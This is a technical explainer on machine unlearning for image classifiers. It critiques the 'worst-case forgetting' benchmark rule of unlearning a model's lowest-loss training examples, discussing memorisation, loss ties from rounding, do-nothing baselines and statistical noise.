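# Worst-case forgetting: unlearning a model's lowest-loss training examples

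## Removing training examples from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually test it on randomly chosen examples. In worst-case forgetting, they instead choose the training examples on which the model has the lowest loss, roughly the ones it predicts correctly and most confidently, because they hypothesize that these are the hardest to remove. Other researchers think similar examples are the easiest to remove.

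Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), and privacy law motivated most of the early work. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to make an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on several grounds, including withdrawal of consent. Deleting a photograph's effect on a model is harder than deleting the photograph from a database, and Velli (2024) notes that erasure from a model may be technically complex. A model can also leak its training data. The EDPB (2024), the EU's board of data protection authorities, lists membership inference among the attacks that can expose this data. In this attack, the attacker guesses from a model's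 outputs whether an example was in its training data. If a developer broke the regulation in building a model, authorities may order the developer to retrain it, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's summary of the board's position.

"Unlearning" has since come to include other tasks, such as removing dangerous knowledge from language models. Worst-case forgetting concerns the older, narrower task of undoing the effect of training on a specific list of examples, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues prefer to call "untraining".

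### One classifier, with and without the forget set

Most experiments in this area use a small image classifier. The CIFAR-10 dataset contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs and airplanes. A neural network (often ResNet-18, a standard design) takes a photograph $x$ and outputs ten probabilities, one per class. Its behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights $w$.

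The loss measures how badly the network does on one example. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$:

$$\ell(w; x, y) = -\log p_w(y \mid x).$$

If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. If it spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes, the loss is about 2.3. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the list of slopes of the average loss $L$, one slope per weight, and a training step moves every weight a little way downhill:

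$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. In practice each step uses a small batch of images, and training makes many passes over the whole collection, until the network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly.

Suppose some people withdraw their photographs. Those examples are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026), each deletion request covers 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images and leaves 45,000. One cannot simply subtract what the 5,000 images contributed, because each training step started from weights shaped by earlier steps. Without those images, all the later steps would have come out differently too.

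The sure way to remove examples from a model is to train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the usual standard of comparison for unlearning methods, but retraining is slow. In *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), retraining on CIFAR-10 took 43 minutes, while the quickest unlearning method tested took about eight seconds. A 43-minute wait is acceptable once but not for every deletion request, and large models take far longer to retrain. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition built around this problem. A model estimates people's ages from face photographs, some of those people ask for their data to be deleted, and the entrants' code must handle the request in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

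### The formal goal

Training involves chance, in the initial weights and in the order of the images, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The target is therefore a whole distribution of models. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $S$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

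$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, no kind of model may be much likelier to come out of unlearning than out of retraining, or the reverse. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two probabilities may differ by a factor of about 1.1, plus the small allowance $\delta$. The definition borrows its form from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person's data.

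Unlearning is exact when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero. For neural networks, all known exact methods require some retraining. One method splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the models whose shards contain a deleted example, but if the forget set touches every shard, every model must be retrained. Approximate unlearning modifies the trained model using little computation. Its $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are generally unknown, so researchers must rely on experiments instead of proofs.

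The definition does not require an unlearned model to misclassify the forget set. A retrained model has learned about frogs from thousands of other frogs and will recognise most of the deleted ones, so an unlearned model should too. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the retrained model still classified 94.8% of the deleted images correctly.

### Cheap ways to change the weights

Write $L_r$ for the model's average loss on the retain set and $L_f$ for its average loss on the forget set. The simplest method, fine-tuning, just carries on training with the retain set:

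$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_r(w).$$

Further training on the retain set relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network's performance on old data to decay once it trains on other data. But this decay may be slight. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete* that once a deep network has minimal loss on the forget set, more gradient descent on the retain set does little to change its predictions on the forget set.

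Gradient ascent attacks the forget set directly, by running the training step backwards:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \nabla L_f(w).$$

Gradient ascent on the examples to be removed has no built-in stopping point. It can raise their loss without limit, but the goal is to raise each example's loss only to the value it would have in a model retrained without them. Nobody knows that value without retraining, and it differs from one example to the next. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. Ascent alone also tends to damage the rest of the model.

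For that reason Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, combine ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. Their baseline NegGrad+ does so in one update, with a weight $\beta$ to balance the two:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\nabla L_r(w) - \beta \nabla L_f(w)\right).$$

SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher". It trains a second copy to match the teacher's output probabilities on the examples to keep (the retain set) and to move away from them on the examples to remove (the forget set), while also applying the ordinary training loss to the retain set. Pursuing both aims at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set and the retain set, then finishes with extra retain passes to repair damage. An optional rewinding step chooses the stopping point by restoring the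 saved version of the model whose error on the forget set is closest to a reference error from comparable held-out images.

Relabelling methods use ordinary gradient descent but give the forget set wrong labels. The objective in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) adds the loss on randomly drawn incorrect labels to a weighted loss on the correctly labelled retain set. SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, also trains on random labels, but changes only the weights where the gradient of the forget-set loss, computed at the original weights, is large. By default, these are about half of the weights. Boundary unlearning, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it, shifts the model's decision boundary, the border between inputs that the model assigns to different classes, to imitate what retraining would have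 done.

Influence-function methods try to calculate the answer in one step. If the original model sits at a minimum of the training loss, then removing the forget set from $N$ training examples should move the weights by approximately

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \nabla \ell(w; x, y),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a deep network one can only approximate $H^{-1}$, and Fan and colleagues found that the results swing widely with the settings of that approximation.

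Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) edits a model's weights without any training steps. It estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set. This can badly damage the model when the forget set is a random tenth of the data, because no weights matter specifically to such a mixture. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), accuracy on the retain set fell to 20% on average after SSD, with a standard deviation of 30 points across runs.

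### Scores, and the score for doing nothing

Almost every paper reports three accuracies. Forget accuracy is the percentage of the forget set that the model classifies correctly; some papers report 100% minus this number as "unlearning accuracy". Retain accuracy is the same measure on the retain set, and test accuracy is the same measure on images that no version of the model trained on. These last two show whether unlearning has damaged the model.

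A membership-inference score measures more than whether the model's answers are right. In the basic attack that Kurmanji and colleagues use, a small classifier learns to tell the model's losses on forgotten images from its losses on test images. The ideal is 50% accuracy, which means the classifier cannot tell them apart. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) instead reports the share of the forget set that an attacker judges to be unseen. Both versions are crude compared with attacks calibrated to each example.

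Each number means little unless it is compared with the retrained model's. The difference between them is the gap to retraining. A model that under-forgets performs better on the forget set than the retrained model, and one that over-forgets performs worse. Over-forgetting is a privacy failure too, because an unusually high loss on one person's photograph can reveal that it was removed.

Fan and colleagues report typical results for unlearning a random 10% of CIFAR-10. The average gap is the mean of the four absolute gaps to retraining.

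| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Judged unseen (%) | Average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 94.76 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 | 43.29 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.37 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 3.78 | 2.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.31 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 4.12 | 0.13 |
| Random labels | 92.39 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 7.15 | 2.64 |
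| Influence functions | 98.93 | 99.20 | 93.20 | 2.67 | 4.06 | 3.22 |
| SalUn | 97.15 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 | 2.66 |

The average gap of 4.12 points for eight seconds of work is hard to judge because the table has no do-nothing baseline, which would be the original model left unchanged and scored as if it had been unlearned. For a rough estimate of that baseline, assume that the original model classifies all its training images correctly, matches the retrained model on test images, and gives the attacker no reason to judge any forgotten image unseen. Its gaps would then be 5.24, 0, 0 and 12.88 points, an average of about 4.5. By this estimate, gradient ascent and fine-tuning barely improve on leaving the model alone, and random labels do worse than leaving it alone. The forget accuracies of ascent and fine-tuning also suggest little improvement. After ascent, the model is about as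 accurate on the forget set as on the retain set, as an unchanged model would be, since a random forget set is just a sample of its training data.

Papers that do include the baseline support this. When Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images of one class from a ResNet, the basic attack was 65.3% accurate against the original model, 64.0% after fine-tuning and 66.7% after NegGrad+, compared with 54.0% against the retrained model. When they removed the whole class, fine-tuning raised the attack's accuracy from 71.1% to 75.6%. Georgiev and colleagues compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, and found that earlier methods often did worse overall than doing nothing. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), every unlearned model's internal representations were closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's, even where its accuracy had moved towards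 the retrained model's.

A small gap between the unlearned model and a retrained one is evidence of unlearning only if the original model's gap was larger. The size of the original gap depends on which examples are in the forget set.

### The habit of random forget sets

Unlearning methods are mostly tested on random forget sets, the training examples to be removed. *SUPREME* (2026), a software framework for comparing these methods, supports requests to remove either a labelled class or a uniformly random sample. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests random samples of 1%, 10% and 50%. Random samples are easy to draw and to compare across papers, and a model retrained without them classifies them about as accurately as test images. In that paper's 10% test on Tiny-ImageNet, a relatively hard collection of photographs, the retrained model classified 58.6% of the forget set and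 58.3% of the test set correctly.

A random forget set tests unlearning on average examples, but real deletion requests may not be average. The formal definition of unlearning is also meant to hold for any forget set, or at least for those likely to occur in practice. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) built forget sets with particular properties and found failures in leading methods that did not show up with random sets. Li and colleagues similarly object that a random draw may produce an easy or a hard subset, and nobody checks which.

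The alternative is to choose the forget set deliberately. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes an "adversarial" forget set, chosen by ranking the training examples with the original model before unlearning begins. Li and colleagues rank by loss and take the lowest-loss examples. Any such test needs a ranking rule, and it is not obvious that the rule should select the examples a model predicts best rather than those it predicts worst or those whose predictions would change most if the model had never trained on them.

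## Which examples the lowest-loss rule selects

The rule uses each training example's loss under the original model, $\ell_i = \ell(w_o; x_i, y_i)$, where $w_o$ are the model's weights before any unlearning. The forget set is the $k$ examples with the lowest loss. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, $k$ is 1,000. The opposite rule, called "best-case forgetting", selects the $k$ examples with the highest loss.

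Both rules need only one pass of the training data through the trained network, whereas *Challenging Forgets* (2024) uses an optimiser to search for hard forget sets. Training code often crops and flips images at random, which gives the same photograph a slightly different loss each time, so the ranking is reproducible only if this is turned off during the pass.

A mislabeled example can also enter the forget set if the model confidently predicts its wrong label, because the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded label.

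### From low loss to typical examples

The usual reason to expect typical examples to have the lowest loss is that training on one example also lowers the loss on similar ones. For instance, a training step on one ordinary frog photograph improves the network's answer on other ordinary frogs, because their gradients point in similar directions. An odd photograph benefits much less from training on the others.

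In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave each image a consistency score (C-score), the share of models that classify it correctly without having trained on it, averaged over training sets of different sizes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 learned the images with the highest C-scores fastest and those with the lowest slowest. On ImageNet, high-scoring images tend to be centred close-ups, while in many low-scoring ones the object is barely visible.

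Some classes are also much more uniform than others. Jiang and colleagues contrast ImageNet's "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid whose photographs all look alike, with "projectile", whose photographs vary widely. The lowest-loss rule doesn't balance the classes, so the forget set could come largely from a few uniform ones. Unlearning it would then partly amount to removing a class, which is a different problem from removing examples scattered across classes.

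An example with low loss may not be typical, because the network may have fitted it individually. Feldman and Zhang (2020) report in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that standard training typically reaches 95–100% accuracy on the training data even when test accuracy is far lower, and that it usually fits obvious outliers and mislabelled images too. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), networks tend to learn atypical and noisy examples, forget them and relearn them, but can still classify every training example correctly by the end of training. At that point, a frog labelled "truck" can have as small a loss as a frog labelled "frog".

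Mislabelled images are probably rare at the very bottom of the loss ranking. The network fits them late in training, while similar images with correct labels push its predictions towards the true class, so their final loss will usually be somewhat higher than a typical image's. CIFAR-10 also has relatively few wrong labels. A lowest-loss forget set from CIFAR-10 is therefore likely to consist mostly of typical images, but the rule does not ensure this, and the risk of selecting mislabelled images grows with the number of wrong labels and the length of training.

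### Four different properties

Li and colleagues describe the lowest-loss examples as representative and easily memorised. This description conflates four properties that often occur together but don't have to: low final loss, early learning, closeness to other examples, and the memorisation score.

An example's final loss is measured on the finished model, so it does not show how early in training the model learned the example. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) measures how early an example is learned by the training step from which the network classifies it correctly for the rest of training. A mislabelled image can have a low final loss without having been learned early.

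Closeness to other examples is a property of the data, and it depends heavily on how distance is measured. Jiang and colleagues compared several measures with the C-score by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. For distances between raw pixels, the correlation never exceeded about 0.15. Distances in the network's last hidden layer did better, provided that neighbours with the same label raised an image's score and neighbours with other labels lowered it. Learning speed did best, with a correlation of about 0.9, so how early a network learns an image is good evidence of how typical the image is.

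The memorisation score measures how much the model's answer on an example depends on having trained on that example. In Feldman's definition, for a training procedure $A$, training data $D$ and example $i$,

$$\operatorname{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

Here $f$ is a trained model, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training. The score is near 0 if models get the example right whether or not they were trained on it, and near 1 if they get it right only after training on it.

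Suppose a dataset contains two ordinary photographs of cats, one labeled "cat" and the other mislabeled "truck". After long training, the model gives each recorded label a probability of 0.999, so both photographs have a loss of 0.001 and the lowest-loss rule treats them alike. Suppose we then train 100 new models on all the data and, for each photograph, 100 more without it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the results one would expect.

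| | Cat labelled "cat" | Cat labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the original model | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Models that give the recorded label after training on it | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Models that give the recorded label without training on it | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Memorisation score | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Models that never trained on the second photograph, a cat labelled "truck", answer "cat", which counts as wrong. The memorisation score depends on how models perform both with and without the photograph in their training data, but the original model's loss is evidence only about models trained with it.

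Examples that are easily memorised in the everyday sense, meaning that the network fits them quickly, are mostly ones it hardly memorises in Feldman's sense. The network usually fits such examples quickly because the rest of the data already supports the right answer, so their memorisation scores are near 0. When Zhao and colleagues sorted examples by memorisation score, the lowest-scoring forget sets were the easiest for most unlearning methods, although the name "worst-case forgetting" implies that they would be the hardest.

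Feldman and Zhang estimate that about 32% of ImageNet's training images have a score of at least 0.3. Those with high scores are a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers, and correctly labelled but unusual images.

The score also measures the effect of removing one example, but a forget set removes many at once. For example, ten nearly identical photographs of an unusual car would each have a score near 0, because the model could still learn from the other nine if one were removed. If all ten are in the forget set, the retrained model may get all of them wrong. Since the lowest-loss rule favours images that resemble one another, low individual scores do not guarantee that the model would behave the same without the whole set.

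### Ranking losses that are all close to zero

Even if low loss were a perfect sign of typicality, the ranking would need to be precise enough to separate the lowest losses. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* that large models have effectively zero training loss, so measures taken at the end of training, such as accuracy, do little to tell examples apart.

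The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Write $z_y$ for the logit of the recorded label. Its margin over all the other classes combined is

$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j},$$

and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. A loss of 0.001 corresponds to a margin of about 6.9. At a margin of 10 the loss is about 0.000045, and at 15 it is about 0.0000003.

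In the common 32-bit format, computers store numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.00000012. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain that standard code adds $e^{-m}$ to 1, where $m$ is the margin, and then takes the logarithm. Once the margin passes about 16.6, the sum rounds to exactly 1, so the computed loss is exactly 0. In their example, with three classes and logits of 9, −9 and −9, the true loss is about 0.00000003, but the standard code returns zero. Examples start to tie at slightly smaller margins, because every margin between roughly 15.5 and 16.6 gives the same smallest nonzero loss.

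The threshold is a margin of about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic but only 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format that saves memory and time. In bf16, every loss below about 0.004 becomes zero, including the losses of both cat photographs above.

If many examples tie at zero loss, the forget set depends on how the sorting routine orders them. If 20,000 images tie and $k$ is 1,000, the forget set is whichever 1,000 the routine lists first, often those that come first in the data file. Zhao and colleagues note that the vast majority of examples are only weakly memorised, so the set would probably still contain mostly typical images, but it would be closer to a random sample than the experimenter intended.

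This is a possible weakness of the rule, not a documented error in any unlearning study. It depends on how large the training makes the margins. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that once their networks had fitted all the training data, further training mostly scaled up the logits. This lowers the loss without changing any prediction, and eventually the loss rounds to zero for a large share of the examples. But their networks were small, their main task was arithmetic with remainders, and they mostly trained without weight decay, a common technique that pulls the weights towards zero and can stop this growth. In one of Barron and colleagues' experiments, weight decay held the margin near 18, which is still above the 32-bit threshold. An image classifier with different settings may never come close to that threshold.

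Ranking examples by margin avoids the rounding and gives the intended order, because the loss always falls as the margin rises. Computing the logarithm with a function designed for numbers close to 1, as Barron and colleagues do, also works.

Training is random, so the ranking of examples can change from run to run even with more precise arithmetic. Kwok and colleagues trained 40 copies of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by several measures of difficulty. Even after they averaged each measure over five runs, the typical image's rank differed by 3–10% of the dataset between one set of five runs and another. In a dataset of 50,000 images, that is 1,500 to 5,000 places, which is more than the size of a 1,000-image forget set. Easy examples' scores varied less between runs than those of hard examples, but they were also closer together, so their ranks changed too. These measures came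 from the course of training rather than the final loss, but a single model's final losses are unlikely to rank images more consistently.

This noise matters if the claim is that typical images are hard to unlearn, because one model's final ranking is weak evidence about which images are typical. For the claim that a particular model will struggle to unlearn its own lowest-loss examples, that model's losses are the right ones to use, even if another model's would differ.

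### Rankings that use more than the final model

One alternative is to average the model's confidence in the recorded label over all the epochs, or passes through the training data:

$$\bar{p}_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{w_t}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $w_t$ are the weights after epoch $t$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes the same idea with the loss in place of the confidence. Either average would separate the two cat photographs, because the network calls both of them cats for much of its training and learns "truck" only late. When Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of CIFAR-10, more than 95% of the quarter with the lowest average confidence were images whose labels they had corrupted.

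Images with high average confidence also tend to have low memorisation scores. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, report a rank correlation of −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These figures cover whole datasets. The correlation could be much weaker among the 1,000 highest-confidence images, since nearly all of them presumably have memorisation scores close to 0.

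A second measure counts forgetting events. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) defines a forgetting event as the network misclassifying an example that it classified correctly one update earlier. An example is "unforgettable" if the network learns it and then never misclassifies it again. An example that the network never learns also has no forgetting events, so it needs separate treatment. All unforgettable examples have a count of zero, so selecting the 1,000 most typical images by this count alone could bring back the problem of ties.

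EL2N, which *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* introduced, measures the error early in training, before the network has had time to fit the exceptions. *Data Pruning* (2026) defines it as

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_{w_t}(x_i) - \mathbf{y}_i \rVert_2,$$

where $p_{w_t}(x_i)$ is the list of class probabilities after a short period of training, $\mathbf{y}_i$ is a list with 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class, and the average is over networks with different starting weights. If an early network is sure that both photographs show cats, the correctly labelled one scores near 0 and the other near 1.41, the largest possible value. EL2N was designed for discarding redundant training data. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), discarding the images with the lowest scores after 20 epochs worked about as well as discarding those with the fewest forgetting events after 200.

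All these measures still come from models that train on the example. The most direct test of whether a model needs an example is the example's loss under models that never saw it. Feldman and Zhang estimate that removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs for 50,000 images. They instead train each model on a random 70% of the data and test it on the other 30%. Averaging over many models then gives scores for all the images at once. As a shortcut, they also tried retraining only the last layer of a network that had already trained on all the data, but this failed completely to detect memorised examples because most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers.

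| Ranking | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | The finished model | One pass over the training data |
| Average confidence | Predictions from every epoch | 73 seconds on CIFAR-10, 17% of the time to retrain, according to Zhao and Triantafillou |
| Forgetting events | A record of correct and incorrect answers during training | Little beyond the training run itself |
| EL2N | Several networks with different starting weights | Several short training runs, of about 20 epochs each |
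| Performance without the example | Many models trained on random subsets | 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet in Feldman and Zhang's experiments |

Average confidence and forgetting events are quick to compute only if somebody kept the records during training. Someone who has only the finished model must train again to get them. Zhao and Triantafillou also test holdout retraining, which avoids this. It involves training the finished model a little further on new images and measuring how much its predictions on each old example change. On CIFAR-10 this takes 69 seconds, but the rank correlation with the memorisation score is only 0.67.

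C-scores take a lot of compute to calculate, but researchers may not need to do this for the standard image datasets, because Jiang and colleagues have published scores for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the scores from different common network designs had rank correlations above 0.91. A researcher could therefore build one forget set from the examples with the lowest losses and another from those with the highest C-scores, and test whether unlearning is difficult because the loss is low or because the images are typical.

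## The 2025 benchmark test on the thousand lowest-loss images

Li and colleagues, who named the lowest-loss rule "worst-case forgetting", benchmarked 23 unlearning methods in six scenarios. For the worst-case scenario, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used the methods to unlearn its 1,000 lowest-loss training images. The results cover 21 methods because the other two, UNSIR and GKT, only remove whole classes. Most hyperparameters, such as step size and number of passes, come from the papers that introduced each method, and an appendix describes the exceptions.

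Li and colleagues expected gradient-based methods to perform poorly, because an image that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero. They concluded that all the methods fail on these images. Several methods did end up far from the retrained model, but including the original model in the comparison removes most of the evidence that low-loss images are especially hard to unlearn.

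### The original model's gap to retraining

The benchmark's forget accuracy column gives the percentage of the forget set classified correctly for the retrained model, but for every other model it gives the difference from that percentage. A model 5 points above the retrained one would therefore correctly classify 95.1% of the random forget set, 98.1% of the lowest-loss set and 72.3% of the highest-loss set.

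The do-nothing baseline is the gap in forget accuracy between the original model and the retrained one. If the original model classifies all its training images correctly, this gap is 100% minus the retrained model's forget accuracy. Li and colleagues also ran the test on Tiny-ImageNet, and the table includes both datasets.

| Forget set | CIFAR-10: retrained model's forget accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: do-nothing gap (points) | Tiny-ImageNet: retrained model's forget accuracy (%) | Tiny-ImageNet: do-nothing gap (points) |
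|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.1 | 9.9 | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| Lowest-loss ("worst case") | 93.1 | 6.9 | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| Highest-loss ("best case") | 67.3 | 32.7 | 38.2 | 61.8 |

By this measure the names are reversed, because the original model is closest to the retrained model on the "worst case" and furthest from it on the "best case".

The assumption of perfect training accuracy matters most for the highest-loss set, because nearly any image the original model misclassifies would be in it. For the CIFAR-10 gap on that set to shrink to 6.9 points, the original model would have to misclassify about 258 of the 1,000 images, or 0.5% of the training set. That is possible for a network whose training stopped early, but a ResNet-18 trained to convergence on CIFAR-10 usually makes almost no training errors.

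The highest-loss results also contain an inconsistency. The benchmark includes a membership-inference score based only on correctness, in which the attacker judges an image unseen if the model misclassifies it. For the retrained model, this score should equal 100% minus its forget accuracy, and in the other tables it does. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 images it should be 32.7, but the paper gives 61.8. That is the correct value for Tiny-ImageNet's highest-loss set, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong table. If the score is right and the forget accuracy is wrong, the do-nothing gap on CIFAR-10 would be 61.8 points, putting the "best case" even further from retraining.

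### What a small gap implies about difficulty

On the lowest-loss set, the retrained model misclassifies 69 of the 1,000 images. A method that changes none of the original model's answers is therefore only 6.9 points from retraining in forget accuracy, the largest gap an under-forgetting method can have. On a random set, the same method is 9.9 points away. A forget accuracy near 100% on the lowest-loss set is thus weak evidence of a special problem with low-loss images, because it is a smaller error there than on any other set.

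A small gap can still be hard to close. The model's answers on typical images may be so stable that closing the last few points takes a lot of work, whereas its answers on odd images may flip after a slight change to the weights. If a method ends 5 points above the retrained model on all three CIFAR-10 sets, it has closed 85% of the original gap on the highest-loss set, 49% on the random set and only 28% on the lowest-loss set. Low-loss images could therefore be the hardest when measured by the share of the gap closed.

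That would be a reasonable reading of the hypothesis, but 1,000 images are too few to test it well. Two percentage points, or twenty images, make up 29% of the gap on the lowest-loss set. Retraining the comparison model with a different random seed could easily shift the result by much of those two points.

Li and colleagues also claim that every method has higher forget accuracy on the lowest-loss set than on random data. Their results contradict this for Amnesiac, MSG, CT and the boundary-unlearning methods. For the other methods, the rise need not mean that unlearning failed. The retrained model's forget accuracy also rises, from 90.1% to 93.1%, so even a perfect unlearning method would show the pattern. A correct answer on a typical image may or may not count as a failure to forget, depending on the criterion of forgetting.

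### Some methods fall short and others overshoot

Forget accuracy measures only whether the model's answers are right. The benchmark's confidence-based membership score, the percentage of the forget set that an attacker judges unseen, also reflects changes in the model's confidence.

For the lowest-loss images, the retrained model scores 12.1. SCRUB scores close to zero, so the attacker still classifies almost all of them as training data. SalUn scores 53.2 and Bad-T scores 71.8. Bad-T, short for "bad teacher", trains the model to imitate the original model on the retain set and a randomly initialised network on the forget set.

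Forgetting is better when the score is closer to the retrained model's 12.1, not when it is higher. The retrained model has never seen any of these 1,000 images, yet the attacker classifies 87.9% of them as seen, because a good classifier is confident about typical images whether or not it trained on them. SalUn overshoots the target by 41 points and Bad-T by 60. The original model presumably scores between 0 and 12.1, so doing nothing would leave a gap of at most 12.1 points. By this measure, both methods leave the model further from the retrained model than it was at the start.

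Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, found a similar weakness in the basic attack, which compares the losses of forgotten and test images. They ran it on ten retrained models for a random CIFAR-100 forget set. The attack correctly identified 10% of the forgotten images as part of the forget set all ten times, even though none of the models had trained on them. Independent guesses would have done this for about 0.1% of the images. The attack's results must have depended on properties of the images themselves, and a forget set chosen for its low loss will make that problem worse.

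The overshoot also counts against the simplest version of the gradient hypothesis. SalUn, which updates the weights by gradient descent on wrong labels, changed the model's confidence on these images far too much. Weak gradients might explain why SCRUB barely moved, but the overshoot in SalUn and Bad-T needs a different explanation, such as too many steps or a bad target. Both methods push the model towards answers that a retrained model would not give.

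### How much of the difference could be chance

The lowest-loss and random sets differ by three points in the retrained model's forget accuracy, and Li and colleagues give no error bars. A rough estimate treats each image as an independent trial. If both forget sets contain 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.901 \times 0.099}{1000} + \frac{0.931 \times 0.069}{1000}} \approx 0.012,$$

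or 1.2 percentage points. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 5.4 points. It is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Repeated experiments in other studies show noise of a similar size. In *LoReUn*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) retrained a ResNet-18 ten times without a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The forget accuracy averaged 94.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. A set of 1,000 images is a fifth as large, so its standard deviation would be about $\sqrt{5}$ times greater, or 0.74 points. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) gives a smaller figure for random forgetting on CIFAR-10, 0.12 points over five seeds. The choice of images also adds noise. In *Challenging Forgets*, results varied more with random forget sets than with optimised ones, even for retrained models.

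The other differences are much less likely to be noise. On CIFAR-10, the highest-loss set is 22.8 points below the random set, about 13 standard errors. On Tiny-ImageNet, the lowest-loss set is 38 points above the random set. So the claim that the original model starts closest to the retrained model on low-loss images has support beyond the three-point difference.

The three-point difference is oddly small, since the retrained model still gets 6.9% of the lowest-loss CIFAR-10 images wrong. These images, 2% of the dataset, should be its most typical, so a retrained model should get nearly all of them right, as it does on the optimised sets in *Challenging Forgets*. The retrained model's error rate is only 30% lower on the lowest-loss set than on the random set for CIFAR-10, but 86% lower for Tiny-ImageNet.

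One possible explanation is that the ranking worked poorly on CIFAR-10. Thousands of images may have tied at zero loss, leaving a forget set close to a random sample. Tiny-ImageNet is harder, so its losses are probably more spread out and ties less common. Ties at zero also wouldn't affect the highest-loss set, which does differ sharply from the random one. Random cropping during the ranking pass could also have made the lowest-loss set close to random, as could a network that fitted many ordinary and unusual images equally well. We can't distinguish these explanations from the published accuracies. Counting the distinct loss values among the selected images would settle whether ties were the cause.

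If the ranking was at fault, the CIFAR-10 experiment was weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, because its "worst case" would contain many fairly ordinary images. The Tiny-ImageNet results would then be better evidence about truly typical images.

### Whether gradients are responsible

A test of whether small gradients cause the difficulty would compare methods that depend on the forget set's gradients with methods that don't, on both low-loss and random images. The benchmark includes many kinds of methods but wasn't designed for that comparison. A finding that all of them fail is evidence against an explanation that applies to only some of them.

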